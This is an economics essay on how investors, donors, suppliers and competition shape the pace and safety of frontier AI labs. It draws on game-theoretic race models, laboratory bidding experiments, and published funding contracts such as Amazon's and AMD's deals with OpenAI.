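Suppose both labs are on the balanced plan, and a supplier has one block of chips that would let the buyer, but not its rival, go fast. The buyer's side would then get 15 and the other side 8. Compared with no sale, the chips are worth only 2 to the buyer. But a lab that expects its rival to buy them if it doesn't would pay up to 7, the difference between 15 and 8. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic nonparticipation*, describe this extra willingness to pay as a preemptive incentive. They also find that some bidders do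 best to stay out of the market, even though this doesn't protect them from the harm of a rival's purchase.

If one lab buys the chips for 7, each side is left with 8 and the supplier has 7. The supplier can earn more by keeping the chips and threatening to sell them to each lab's rival unless that lab pays. Each side would pay up to 5 to stay at 13 instead of falling to 8, so the supplier can collect 10 without selling anything. Jehiel and colleagues show that a seller can gain in this way when the harm to losers is large compared with the buyer's profit. In the example, the harm is 5 and the profit is 2.

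In their 1994 working paper, Jehiel and colleagues add that groups of buyers cannot disrupt the seller's best auction if buyers cannot pay one another. The seller must also be able to carry out its threats and keep its promises. After selling one block for 7, the supplier in the example would be tempted to sell a second block to the other lab, whose side would pay up to 1 to get 9 instead of 8. Both labs would then be fast. So the labs' fear of each other can leave the chips unsold if the supplier can commit to its threats and promises, and can contribute to a race if it can't.

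### Rewarding speed to make a rival back down

Owners sometimes try to influence competitors by giving their managers a goal that differs from the owners' own. Economists call this strategic delegation. It can work when the rival would rather give way, but it would achieve nothing in the two-lab example, where the rival goes fast regardless.

Suppose each side gets 6 instead of 9 if both labs go fast, and the other numbers stay the same. Each lab now wants to go fast only if the other doesn't. Lab A's investors could publicly promise its managers a bonus of 3 for going fast. If the managers otherwise want whatever is best for their side, they will now go fast whatever Lab B does. Lab B sees this and stays balanced, because its side then gets 8 instead of 6, and A's side gets 15. If B's investors make the same promise, both labs go fast and each side gets 6. Without the bonuses, the labs could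 have settled on only one of them going fast.

A bonus that A's investors pay Lab A for speed can make Lab B slow down only if Lab B sees the bonus before choosing its own pace and the investors can't secretly cancel it. Lab B must also be inclined to slow down when Lab A speeds up. If Lab B tends to copy Lab A's pace, A's investors do better to reward caution.

According to Gan, if one lab slows a little in a race between N nearly equal labs, the others slow too only if the winner's prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With two labs this condition always holds, so the other lab slows too. With four labs, the prize must be more than eight times what each lab keeps. This suggests that investors have more reason to reward aggression when there are many labs and the prize is modest.

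### How much faster would competing labs go?

Gan's estimate of 18 months for racing labs and 69 months under a common rule comes from comparing what a month of delay does with what it costs. Delay gives safety research more time, so it usually lowers the total risk of catastrophe. A lab accepts another month only if this reduction in cumulative hazard is above a certain hurdle:

- Under a common rule, the hurdle is r.
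- For a racing lab, it is N·r + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize as a share of everything the labs have at stake, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each lab counts only 1/N of the hazard that its own speed adds. The other term is the gain from taking the prize from rivals, which disappears if all the labs slow down together. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 0.25% a month under a common rule and 8.25% a month for a racing lab. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the racing lab's hurdle.

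Gan takes the 18 months, three companies and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project's worked example. In that example, the chance falls to 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and a government caps it. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the prize is half of what is at stake. He also assumes that racing labs spend 5% of their computing power on safety and half on capability research, and he sets κ so that the labs choose to spend half on capability research.

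| Change to the baseline | Months when labs race | Months under a common rule | Chance of catastrophe: racing, common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 69 | 75%, 6% |
| Two labs | 28 | 69 | 53%, 6% |
| Four or five labs | 15 | 69 | 81%, 6% |
| Head start matters half as much | 29 | 69 | 49%, 6% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 36 | 84 | 75%, 4% |
| 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed | 18 | about 48 | 25%, 4% |
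| Common rule may add at most 12 months | 18 | 30 | 75%, 47% |

A common rule slows the labs in every row, but by very different amounts. In the baseline, it nearly halts capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power, and the takeoff finishes only because computing power keeps doubling. Gan's method also fails if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, because no value of κ would then make racing labs spend half of their computing power on research.

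The model doesn't include funders, but they could affect the discount rate. Suppose impatient investors raised it from 3% to 6% a year. On Gan's figures, the racing hurdle would rise only from 8.25% to 9% a month. But the benefit of another month changes so little at high research shares that the labs would put more than 75% of their computing power into research and finish the takeoff in just under 16 months. Under a common rule, the takeoff would still last between 55 and 69 months at the higher discount rate.

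Funding one lab's restraint would achieve much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cut its research to 0.06% of computing power, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement a common rule would bring. Labs also respond to better safety research by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the old pace, but only to 66% once the labs sped up. The White House accord of September 2026 does not change the racing hurdle, since it sets no limit on speed.

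*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) more directly models how firms divide scarce resources between reaching artificial general intelligence first and making it safe. In the model, when the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

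In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival forward, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago News, extra resources can make development safer when there are few competitors, because firms spend part of the extra on safety. The model takes resources as given and does not cover who would supply them or on what terms, but its results suggest that the same grant or investment could lower the risk when there are few firms and raise it when there are many.

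In Tsoy's model, by contrast, competition can push firms to invest more in safety, but not consistently, because it also cuts the profits that pay for that investment. Which model fits a lab probably depends on the kind of accident. The risk of losing customers to rivals gives a lab a reason to prevent ordinary failures, but not a catastrophe that would eliminate the rivals too.

### When labs can hold back without a rule

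In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would limit their own speed without an outside rule. Each firm can raise its capability at a speed of at most 1. The firms risk a disaster, which would end both firms' profits, only when the more advanced firm is ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady speed g. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

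The result depends on the hazard λ, the rate at which disasters occur when the leader is above the threshold. If λ is the same at any distance above it, there are three cases:

| Hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race; they cannot stay at the threshold together |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either race or stay at the threshold |
| Above (1 − g)α | Stay at the threshold; always racing is not an equilibrium |

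The lower limit is what each firm gives up when both slow to the speed of safety research. Its profits grow more slowly, but so does the damage from its rival's progress. The upper limit is what a firm gives up when it slows alone. This loss is larger because the rival keeps advancing.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, the firms could either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Suppose investors at both firms then reward capability more heavily, raising α to 3. The limits become 1 and 1.5, and with the same hazard the firms can no longer hold back. Fudenberg and Koh don't model investors, but their formulas show how investors' terms could make restraint impossible even if the hazard stays the same.

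Patience also makes restraint easier to sustain if the hazard grows as the leader moves further ahead, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race. The firms in the model ignore losses to the public, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they cared about those losses.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a delay. A firm that breaks an understanding to hold back can therefore build a lead before its rival reacts. When the hazard is in the middle range, the firms can hold back only if the delay is short enough. Above that range, they can hold back however long the delay is, but racing together is also an equilibrium.

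### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a contest. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online. Each participant ran a company competing with one other, and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned 2.4 points per round instead of 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

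The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two companies split the prize if they tied. A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

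Two participants who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each on average. If both always chose Unsafe, they would each earn about 61 in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. In the 60% and 90% groups, both would therefore be much better off choosing Safe, as the two labs would be if they both held back.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, also did not predict their choices.

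The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds by a factor of about 1.8 for a participant who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. It was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It applied when both participants had just chosen Safe, and seems to have reversed when a participant had just chosen Unsafe.

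Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. The setbacks also hit only the company that had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe at one lab would harm the others. The companies had no backers either. A real lab that falls behind may lose its next round of funding, which could make falling behind matter more than it did in the experiment.

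### Investors who own part of both labs

An investor with shares in both labs loses money on one when the other harms it, so common ownership could make a race less intense. Suppose each lab gives its rival's payoff a weight w, where 0 means it ignores the rival's payoff and 1 means it values that payoff as much as its own.

If Lab B follows the balanced plan, Lab A's side gets 13 + 13w from the balanced plan and 15 + 8w from the fast one, so the balanced plan is at least as good when w is 0.4 or more. If Lab B follows the fast plan, Lab A's side gets 8 + 15w from the balanced plan and 9 + 9w from the fast one, so the balanced plan is at least as good when w is 1/6 or more.

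| Weight on the rival's payoff | Best reply to a balanced rival | Best reply to a fast rival | Total for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | Fast | Fast | 18 |
| Between 1/6 and 0.4 | Fast | Balanced | 23 |
| Above 0.4 | Balanced | Balanced | 26 |

In the middle range, each lab does the opposite of its rival. Moderate common ownership might then slow one lab and leave the other racing, and investors would have a reason to use bonuses to make sure theirs was the fast one.

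A weight of 0.4 requires a lot of shared ownership. When principals bid truthfully, Lab A chooses the plan with the highest total payoff to all its principals, including what they earn from Lab B, so the weight is the share of Lab B's total payoff that goes to Lab A's principals. If twelve funds each received 1% of that payoff, the weight would be only 0.12, and both labs would still go fast.

Even this calculation may overstate the effect. Many investors hold small stakes and have little say over a lab's pace, and the managers who set that pace usually own shares in their own lab but not in its rival. A shared investor may also be hedging, happy for both labs to go fast as long as it owns part of the winner. If shared investors did persuade competing labs to slow down, they might also persuade them to charge customers more.

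Labs may try to prevent shared ownership. Clark's *Will OpenAI's Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?* reports, citing two people with direct knowledge of the request, that OpenAI privately asked investors in its $6.6 billion funding round to stop backing Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity and Safe Superintelligence. Clark writes that venture capital firms used to routinely avoid backing rivals, but increasingly back them to hedge their bets. A request like OpenAI's could make it harder for competitors to raise money and so slow them down. It would also give OpenAI's investors less reason to care what happens to those competitors, which makes a race more likely in the two-lab example.

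Many investors have backed both companies anyway. Deep News' *Capital Shows No Allegiance*, an article on a brokerage's news feed, counted at least 12 direct investors in OpenAI that also joined an Anthropic funding round announced in February. They included Fidelity, Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund. The article is a weak source, and its figure of about $300 billion for Anthropic's round is hard to believe next to the $100 billion it reports for OpenAI's. It also doesn't give the size of the shared investors' stakes, so the weight these investors give to the rival lab could be well below 1/6.

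## Do real bidders behave as the models assume?

In the bad equilibrium of the three-plan example, each principal bids on its favourite plan and offers nothing for the compromise. When Kirchsteiger and Prat ran a similar auction with people, most participants bid in roughly this way.

### Bidding for the favourite

*Lobbying and Corruption*, a set of lecture slides by Tremewan, describes the design. Two subjects played firms that wanted different policies, and each could offer a politician money for any of three policies. A computer played the politician and chose the policy with the highest total offer, breaking ties at random. Each subject played each firm three times. Payoffs were in Dutch guilders, and offers were in steps of 0.05.

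| | Policy I | Policy II | Policy III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to firm A | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Worth to firm B | 0 | 7 | 12 |
| Total | 17 | 18 | 12 |
| A's offers in the natural equilibrium | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B's offers in the natural equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 11.95 |
| A's offers in the truthful equilibrium | 10.95 | 5 | 0 |
| B's offers in the truthful equilibrium | 0 | 6 | 10.95 |

Policy II, the compromise, has the highest total. It wins by 5 cents if both firms bid truthfully, but policy I wins by 5 cents if each firm bids only on its favourite.

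In *Common Agency and Computational Complexity* (1999), an earlier version of their paper, Kirchsteiger and Prat report that policy I won 65% of the matches and policy II less than 5%. Policy III, the worst of the three, must therefore have won at least 30%. With those shares, the firms and the politician together averaged at most about 15.6 guilders a match. They would have averaged 18 if policy II had always won, and about 15.7 if the policy had been picked at random.

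The offers fitted neither equilibrium well. Subjects offered less for their favourite policy than the natural equilibrium predicts, and they did offer something for policy II. A truthful firm A would offer about 6 more for policy I than for policy II, because policy I is worth about 6 more to it. Most subjects left a much wider gap between the two offers, often wider than any offer for policy II they had so far seen from the other side. By Tremewan's count, 94% of A's schedules and 83% of B's made policy II unlikely to win. Subjects who meet such offers learn that money offered for policy II, the compromise, is wasted, and the natural equilibrium did predict offers better as subjects gained experience.

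Kirchsteiger and Prat attribute the result to the difficulty of the calculation. They prove that a natural equilibrium always exists and is much easier to compute than a truthful one. *Static Common Agency And Political Influence*, a survey of the political applications, also lists how much the model assumes about people's behaviour as one of this literature's weaknesses.

The experiment was a hard test for truthful bidding because moving from the natural to the truthful equilibrium would have earned each firm only about 1 guilder more and raised the total by about 6%. In the three-plan example, the investor and the donor would each gain 3, and the total would rise by 30%, from 10 to 13. People might look harder for a compromise when it is worth more to them, but the experiment used only one set of payoffs, so it could not test this.

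The subjects also bid without talking to each other, so the result counts against the idea that bidders settle on truthful offers without communication. It doesn't test Bernheim and Whinston's argument about bidders who can talk.

An AI lab's investors and donors can talk to each other, they have lawyers and advisers, and they negotiate for weeks over sums that justify the effort. This should make truthful bidding more likely than it was among the experiment's subjects. But the experiment made every offer binding and had only two bidders and three policies. A real investor has to guess how many other offers the lab has, and may doubt that the lab will keep to a plan after taking the money. The politician in the experiment couldn't suggest the compromise, and a lab that could might not want to, because the politician, who plays the lab's role, would earn 12 in the natural equilibrium and only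 11 in the truthful one.

### When the principals disagree more

The theory also predicts that an agent earns more when its principals want different things, and only covers its cost when they prefer the same option. *Horizontal and Vertical Conflict* (Galiani, Long and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 90 students at Xiamen University in China.

In each round, the computer put the students into groups of three and randomly made one the agent and the other two principals. The agent chose one of three tax rates to fund a public good, and the principals could offer the agent points for choosing each rate. Principals with the same income wanted the same rate, and they disagreed more the more their incomes differed. The students played 4 practice rounds and then 16 for money.

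| Income gap between the principals | Predicted payment to the agent | Average payment to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.56 |
| Moderate | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Large | 1.33 | 0.78 |

Agents earned more when the principals disagreed more, but the increase from the first row to the last was only about a sixth of the predicted increase. The agents' choices were much closer to the theory. The average tax rate stayed between 48% and 50% in all three cases, and the theory predicts almost no change.

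The statistical support is mixed. The rise from a moderate gap to a large one was significant, but the rise from no gap to a moderate one was not. The rise from no gap to a large one was significant only before Galiani and colleagues controlled for the students' characteristics. Even the significant results deserve some caution, because there were only five sessions and students in the same session learned from one another's play.

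The strangest result is in the first row of the table, where principals who agreed with each other and with the agent still paid for a policy that the agent would have chosen for nothing. Confusion probably explains part of this. About 57% of the students answered every question correctly in a quiz on the rules, and among them the increase from no gap to a large one was twice as big, though still only a third of the prediction. The stakes were also tiny, since a point was worth 10 US cents and two principals who wasted 0.56 points lost less than 6 cents between them.

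If better understanding brings people closer to the theory, professional negotiators should come closer still. In *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment*, Potters and van Winden (2000) recruited both professional lobbyists and students, but they played a signalling game, in which players convey information to a decision-maker rather than offer payment for each action.

The direction of the result seems more likely to apply to a lab than the amounts do. Backers who disagree about a lab's pace should expect to pay it more than backers who agree. Backers who agree may also overpay, and they are less likely to notice than the students were. The students knew the agent's income and could work out which tax rate it would choose without any payment. A donor usually can't tell what a lab would have done without the grant.

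### Several principals and several agents

Prat and Rustichini's model, in which every principal can pay every agent, has done better in the laboratory. In *Games played through agents in the laboratory* (Ensthaler, Huck and Leutgeb, 2019), people played the principals and computers played the agents. The theory predicted the agents' actions very well, but the principals' offers differed systematically from its predictions.

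The labs can act as the theory predicts even when their backers' offers do not match it. In the earlier example with two labs, each lab's backers offered 2 for their own lab to go fast and 2 for the rival lab to stay balanced. Suppose Lab A's backers instead offer their own lab only 1 for going fast. Lab A still takes the 2 from B's backers and stays balanced, so both labs do what the theory predicts. But B's backers are now paying more than they need to, and in equilibrium they would cut their offer.

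The offers of Lab A's backers also fail a condition that Prat and Rustichini call weak truthfulness. A principal meets it if, given its offers, no other combination of the agents' actions would leave it better off. Lab A's backers net 11 when both labs are balanced, but at their new offers they would net 12 if only their own lab went fast. Han and Leal (2024) point out in *Competing Mechanisms in Games Played Through Agents* that the subjects in Ensthaler and colleagues' experiment violated weak truthfulness even though the outcomes were efficient.

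Ensthaler and colleagues explain the offers with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and make a mistake less often the more they would lose by it. They tested the model on data they had not used to fit it, and conclude that it suits games of this kind particularly well. If real funders make the same sort of errors, the theory will predict which plan a lab adopts more accurately than it predicts how much each funder pays.

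The number of options may explain why these principals reached efficient outcomes when Kirchsteiger and Prat's subjects did not. If each agent has only two actions and cares only about money, every equilibrium without randomisation is weakly truthful and therefore efficient. With two actions, there is no compromise that principals could fail to bid on, and a principal's bid on its favourite alone shows all that matters, which is how much more it values that action than the other.

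This suggests that how a lab presents its plans to its backers could matter. Suppose the lab in the three-plan example asked them to choose between only the fast and balanced plans. The investor would gain 2 from the fast plan and the donor 5 from the balanced one, so the balanced plan would win. It would also beat the paced plan, because the investor would gain 5 from the balanced plan and the donor 2 from the paced one. The balanced plan loses only when all three are offered together and neither backer bids on it. Backers who knew that a second choice was coming might bid differently on the first, so this approach works best when the lab really has only two options left.

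The computerised agents are a limitation because they will switch plans for an extra cent, which a company with staff, customers and half-built data centres won't do. Real labs also have views about one another's plans, unlike the agents in Prat and Rustichini's model.

### Asking the agents who broke ranks

Han and Leal ran a newer test in which people also played the agents in some sessions. The agents see every principal's offers, so a principal could make its payments depend on what they report about the other principals.

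The experiment had two principals and two agents, and each agent had two actions. It worked as follows:

1. Each principal announces two payment schedules, a normal one and one designed to punish the other principal for changing its offers.
2. Each principal sees what the other has announced, and either keeps its own announcement or replaces it with a simple fixed offer to each agent.
3. The agents report to a principal whether the other one has changed its offers.
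4. If both agents report a change, the punishing schedule applies. If both report no change, the normal one applies. If their reports conflict, the principal pays them nothing.

The last rule gives each agent a reason to tell the truth if it expects the other to. But the punishing schedule sometimes pays the agents a different amount from the normal one, and they can then gain by both telling the same lie.

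Theory gives little guidance about the result, because any of the four combinations of actions can be an equilibrium. In practice, efficient outcomes were the most common, whether the agents were people or computers, and they occurred more often than by chance. Both agents told the truth in 67.3% of cases. About 29% of the agents never lied, and about another 15% lied less than a tenth of the time.

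Lying together became more common with practice. Han and Leal estimate that its average probability rose from about 9% at the start of the experiment to just under 20% at the end, and to nearly 40% in many groups. Agents lied together more often when they had more to gain. But groups that lied together at least once earned about 8% less than groups that never did, because their members' reports often conflicted, and then they got nothing.

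A donor might use the same idea by asking two labs whether an investor had broken an understanding about pace. The experiment gives some reason to trust matching answers at first, but less reason later. The agents in the experiment had to learn to coordinate through their reports. Labs could get better at lying together than these subjects did, because they deal with one another for years, their staff move between them, and their executives can telephone each other. A donor also needs a credible way to withhold money when the answers conflict. An investor's signed contract would be better evidence than either lab's word.

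### What tariffs imply about politicians

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from trade policy. Taken literally, Goldberg and Maggi's estimate of b implies that a politician values a dollar of general welfare at 50 to 88 dollars of contributions, which would make the politician extremely public-spirited.

Suppose a tariff gives an organised industry $1 at the expense of people who belong to no organised group. A politician who puts a weight of b + 1 on the industry's gain and b on the others' loss accepts the tariff only if the others lose less than 1 + 1/b dollars. That limit is $1.02 when b is 50 and about $1.01 when b is 88. At these weights, the politician would reject almost any tariff that wasted more than a cent or two for each dollar it transferred.

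The estimate also implies very large contributions. The politician could choose free trade and collect nothing, so the lobbies must at least compensate him for the welfare lost to protection. If protection costs the country $1 billion a year, their contributions must come to at least $50 billion a year with b at 50, and $88 billion with b at 88. American interest groups spend far less than that on federal politics. If the theory is right about how contributions work, either protection does almost no harm or the estimate of b is much too high.

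There are several possible explanations for this. The estimate is based on which industries get protection and how much, so anything else that holds tariffs down will look like concern for general welfare. Trade treaties, fear of retaliation and objections from firms that buy imported parts all have this effect. Contributions may also buy a meeting with the politician rather than a vote. And since no court will enforce a politician's promise to a lobby, a sensible lobby won't pay the full value of the policy in advance.

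I would not carry the number over to a lab, for which Goldberg and Maggi's data offer no evidence either way.

The weight a politician gives to general welfare depends partly on voters, who can remove him, whereas the public can't vote out a lab's board. But in the earlier example, a lab would switch to the paced plan with b at only 1.5, so even a small fraction of the American estimate would be enough. The doubt about enforcement applies better to labs, because a lab's informal assurance about its pace is closer to a politician's promise than to a signed contract, which an investor can sue over.

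### Doctors with several insurers

In all the bidding experiments above, the principals could pay directly for what the agent did, so the experiments don't test the prediction that several funders will pay too little for hidden effort. American health insurance is a natural place to test it, because several insurers usually pay the same doctors and none of them can watch how carefully the doctors work.

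Suppose a medical practice could hire a nurse to keep track of its chronically ill patients. The nurse costs $100,000 a year and saves each of five insurers $30,000 in hospital bills, so the insurers would gain $50,000 in total if they shared the cost. But if four of them pay nothing extra, the fifth has no reason to start, and the practice could go without a nurse for years.

Many American doctors earn a fee for each service, with little or no reward for keeping patients healthy, as the theory predicts. This is weak evidence, because Canadian provinces also pay most doctors by the service, even though each has a single public insurer for that care. A better test would compare practices that depend on one insurer with similar practices that deal with many. But an insurer large enough to dominate a practice can also bargain for lower prices, so the practices would differ in more than the number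 of insurers. Studying a sudden change in how one large insurer pays would be more informative, especially if we could also see whether other insurers followed or cut their own rewards.

Economists also disagree about what the models predict. *An Experimental Examination of Common Agency* studies an agent that answers to several regulators and derives an equilibrium in which the agent keeps powerful incentives, contrary to earlier results. It then tests the competing predictions in an experiment.

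The problem is probably worse for a lab than for doctors in one respect, because an insurer can tie a bonus to its own patients, while a lab's safety work protects all its funders at once, so none of them can buy a separate share. A lab is the easier case in another respect, because it has a few large backers, each with enough at stake to negotiate its own terms and find out who the others are, whereas a large insurer deals with thousands of practices and tends to use standard contracts.

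## What do investors and cloud partners pay a lab to do?

The published contracts between frontier labs and their backers cover far less than the offer schedules of a menu auction. They tie money to a few events, such as a stock-market listing or the delivery of a certain quantity of chips. None of the disclosed events concerns how carefully the lab tests its models.

### What the contracts reward

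The most detailed public document is Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator about its investment in OpenAI. On February 27, 2026, Amazon agreed to buy $15 billion of OpenAI's shares at the end of March and another $35 billion later. Amazon could buy the second batch at any time, but had to buy it if OpenAI listed its shares in the United States or reached certain milestones, which Amazon blacked out of the public copy. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028, or sooner if the two companies ended a separate agreement to put OpenAI's models into Amazon's services.

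Two days before the signing, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that the milestone might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that reasons at least as well as people across most tasks. GeekWire doubts this, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not doing new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". His remark doesn't settle the matter, because a payment triggered by AGI doesn't end the deal.

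Amazon had paid the whole sum by July 31, 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had not gone public and Amazon gave no reason for paying. LiFO's *Amazon*, a Greek report based on the Financial Times, adds that OpenAI had met neither condition. Amazon seems to have used its right to buy early.

Amazon gets shares for its $35 billion, so the full sum isn't a reward to OpenAI. If the shares are worth $45 billion, Amazon will want to buy them before the deadline whether or not OpenAI reaches the milestone, so reaching it only gets OpenAI the money sooner. If the shares are worth $25 billion, Amazon would rather not buy them, but reaching the milestone obliges it to, and OpenAI gains $10 billion. In the terms of the menu auction, Amazon's offer for the milestone is then $10 billion. The offer is worth more than that to a lab that can't raise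 the money elsewhere.

By the same reasoning, Amazon had little to gain on price by paying early, since it could have bought the same shares on the same terms later. It may have wanted OpenAI to have more cash for computing power, some of which OpenAI would buy from Amazon. When the two companies announced the investment, OpenAI also agreed to spend another $100 billion over eight years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips.

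The chipmaker AMD came closer to a true offer schedule. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes a warrant, issued on October 5, 2025, that lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI earns the right to the shares in stages as it buys AMD's chips. The first stage comes after AMD delivers one gigawatt of chips, and the last requires purchases of six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, up to $600. At that price, the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

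The warrant rewards OpenAI for buying from AMD, not for buying more chips overall. If OpenAI had already planned to buy six gigawatts from Nvidia, AMD's much larger rival, it could switch suppliers and collect the shares without training models any faster. The warrant speeds up capability work only to the extent that cheaper chips lead OpenAI to buy more in total.

Anthropic's recent deals are harder to classify. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google committed $10 billion in April 2026 and will add $30 billion if Anthropic hits performance targets, but it doesn't specify the targets. They could concern revenue, model quality or Anthropic's use of Google's chips. Anthropic secured $5 billion from Amazon the same week. Business Today's *Google to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, may add $30 billion more* (2026) describes a further $20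 billion from Amazon only as possible "over time".

The only published trigger that clearly concerned capability is no longer in force. Under terms announced in October 2025, OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until a panel of experts verified that it had reached AGI (Microsoft, 2025). *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the share as 20%. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, it would pay Microsoft $10 billion, so reaching AGI a year earlier could save it that much. Microsoft would lose the same amount, so it had good reason to want verification to come later. A principal's contract can therefore reward an outcome that the principal would prefer to postpone.

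In April 2026, the two companies agreed that the payments would continue through 2030 at the same rate, subject to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Willison (2026), a software developer who compared the successive announcements, concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. OpenAI would no longer save money on this contract by reaching AGI sooner.

| Deal | Conditional payment | Trigger | Kind of trigger | Latest reported status |
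|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and OpenAI, February 2026 | $35 billion for shares, after an initial $15 billion | Secret milestones or a US listing | Unknown; corporate form | Paid by July 31, 2026, without a listing |
| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | Up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each | Purchases of 1 to 6 gigawatts of chips, and AMD's share price | Compute bought | Warrant runs until October 2030 |
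| Google and Anthropic, April 2026 | $30 billion for shares, after an initial $10 billion | Undisclosed performance targets | Unknown | Announced as conditional |
| Amazon and Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $20 billion, after an initial $5 billion | Undisclosed | Unknown | $15 billion of Amazon's total commitment unpaid on July 31, 2026 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, October 2025 | End of OpenAI's revenue share | Experts verify AGI | Capability | Replaced in April 2026 |

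No published trigger in the table rewards safety, though the secret terms could. Amazon's agreement with OpenAI refers to a "Specified Event" that could suspend or end the commitment, but the public copy omits the definition. The event might be a serious accident, a lawsuit or a change in who controls the company.

The agreement did indirectly penalize some disasters. Amazon had to pay only if OpenAI's assurances about its business were still true, apart from errors too small to seriously harm the company. An accident that left OpenAI facing ruinous lawsuits might therefore have let Amazon refuse to pay. An accident that mainly harmed the public might not have given Amazon this option, which ended with its last payment.

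The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI also limited how much computing power Microsoft could put into certain models. According to OpenAI, the limits applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared that AGI existed. They did not apply to OpenAI, and were well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. They were probably meant to protect OpenAI from competition by Microsoft.

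### Investments that come back as cloud spending

A cloud company can recover part of an investment by selling computing power to the lab it has invested in. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, examined these arrangements in a staff report in January 2025. According to Jing, who worked on the inquiry and owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft, the commission found that Microsoft had in effect tied its investment in OpenAI to spending on Microsoft's cloud, and that Amazon had done the same with Anthropic.

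Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab must spend $8 billion of it on that company's servers, which cost $5 billion to run. The cloud company makes a $3 billion profit on the servers, so it gives up only $7 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. A smaller cloud company might run the same servers just as cheaply but not have $10 billion to invest. Jing argues that firms such as CoreWeave can lose a lab's business this way even if their service is no worse.

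The condition makes the investment worth less than its face value to the lab, unless the lab would have chosen that cloud anyway. If the lab could have bought the same computing power elsewhere for $7 billion, the $10 billion is worth $9 billion to it.

A spending commitment also removes a financial benefit of slowing down. A lab that rents servers by the month saves money when it pauses a training run, but a lab that must pay for the servers regardless does not. It could use them for safety tests at little extra cost, so the commitment doesn't directly favour capability work. But the lab needs revenue to pay its bills, which gives it a reason to prioritise whatever earns money soonest, and that is more likely to be a new product than a longer test.

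### When one cloud company wants the lab to itself

Some suppliers want to keep rivals out altogether, not just secure a minimum amount of spending. *Exclusive Dealing* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) starts from a similar dispute over dress patterns. In 1922, an American court struck down a contract that barred a Boston shop from selling patterns from any manufacturer except Standard Fashion. The court feared that such contracts would give a single firm a monopoly in hundreds of small towns.

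The legal scholar Robert Bork later objected that a manufacturer has to pay for exclusivity. A shop that gives up other brands loses sales, so it will want a lower price or other compensation. Bork concluded that Standard must have had a better reason than shutting out competitors, such as getting the shop to work harder at selling Standard's patterns.

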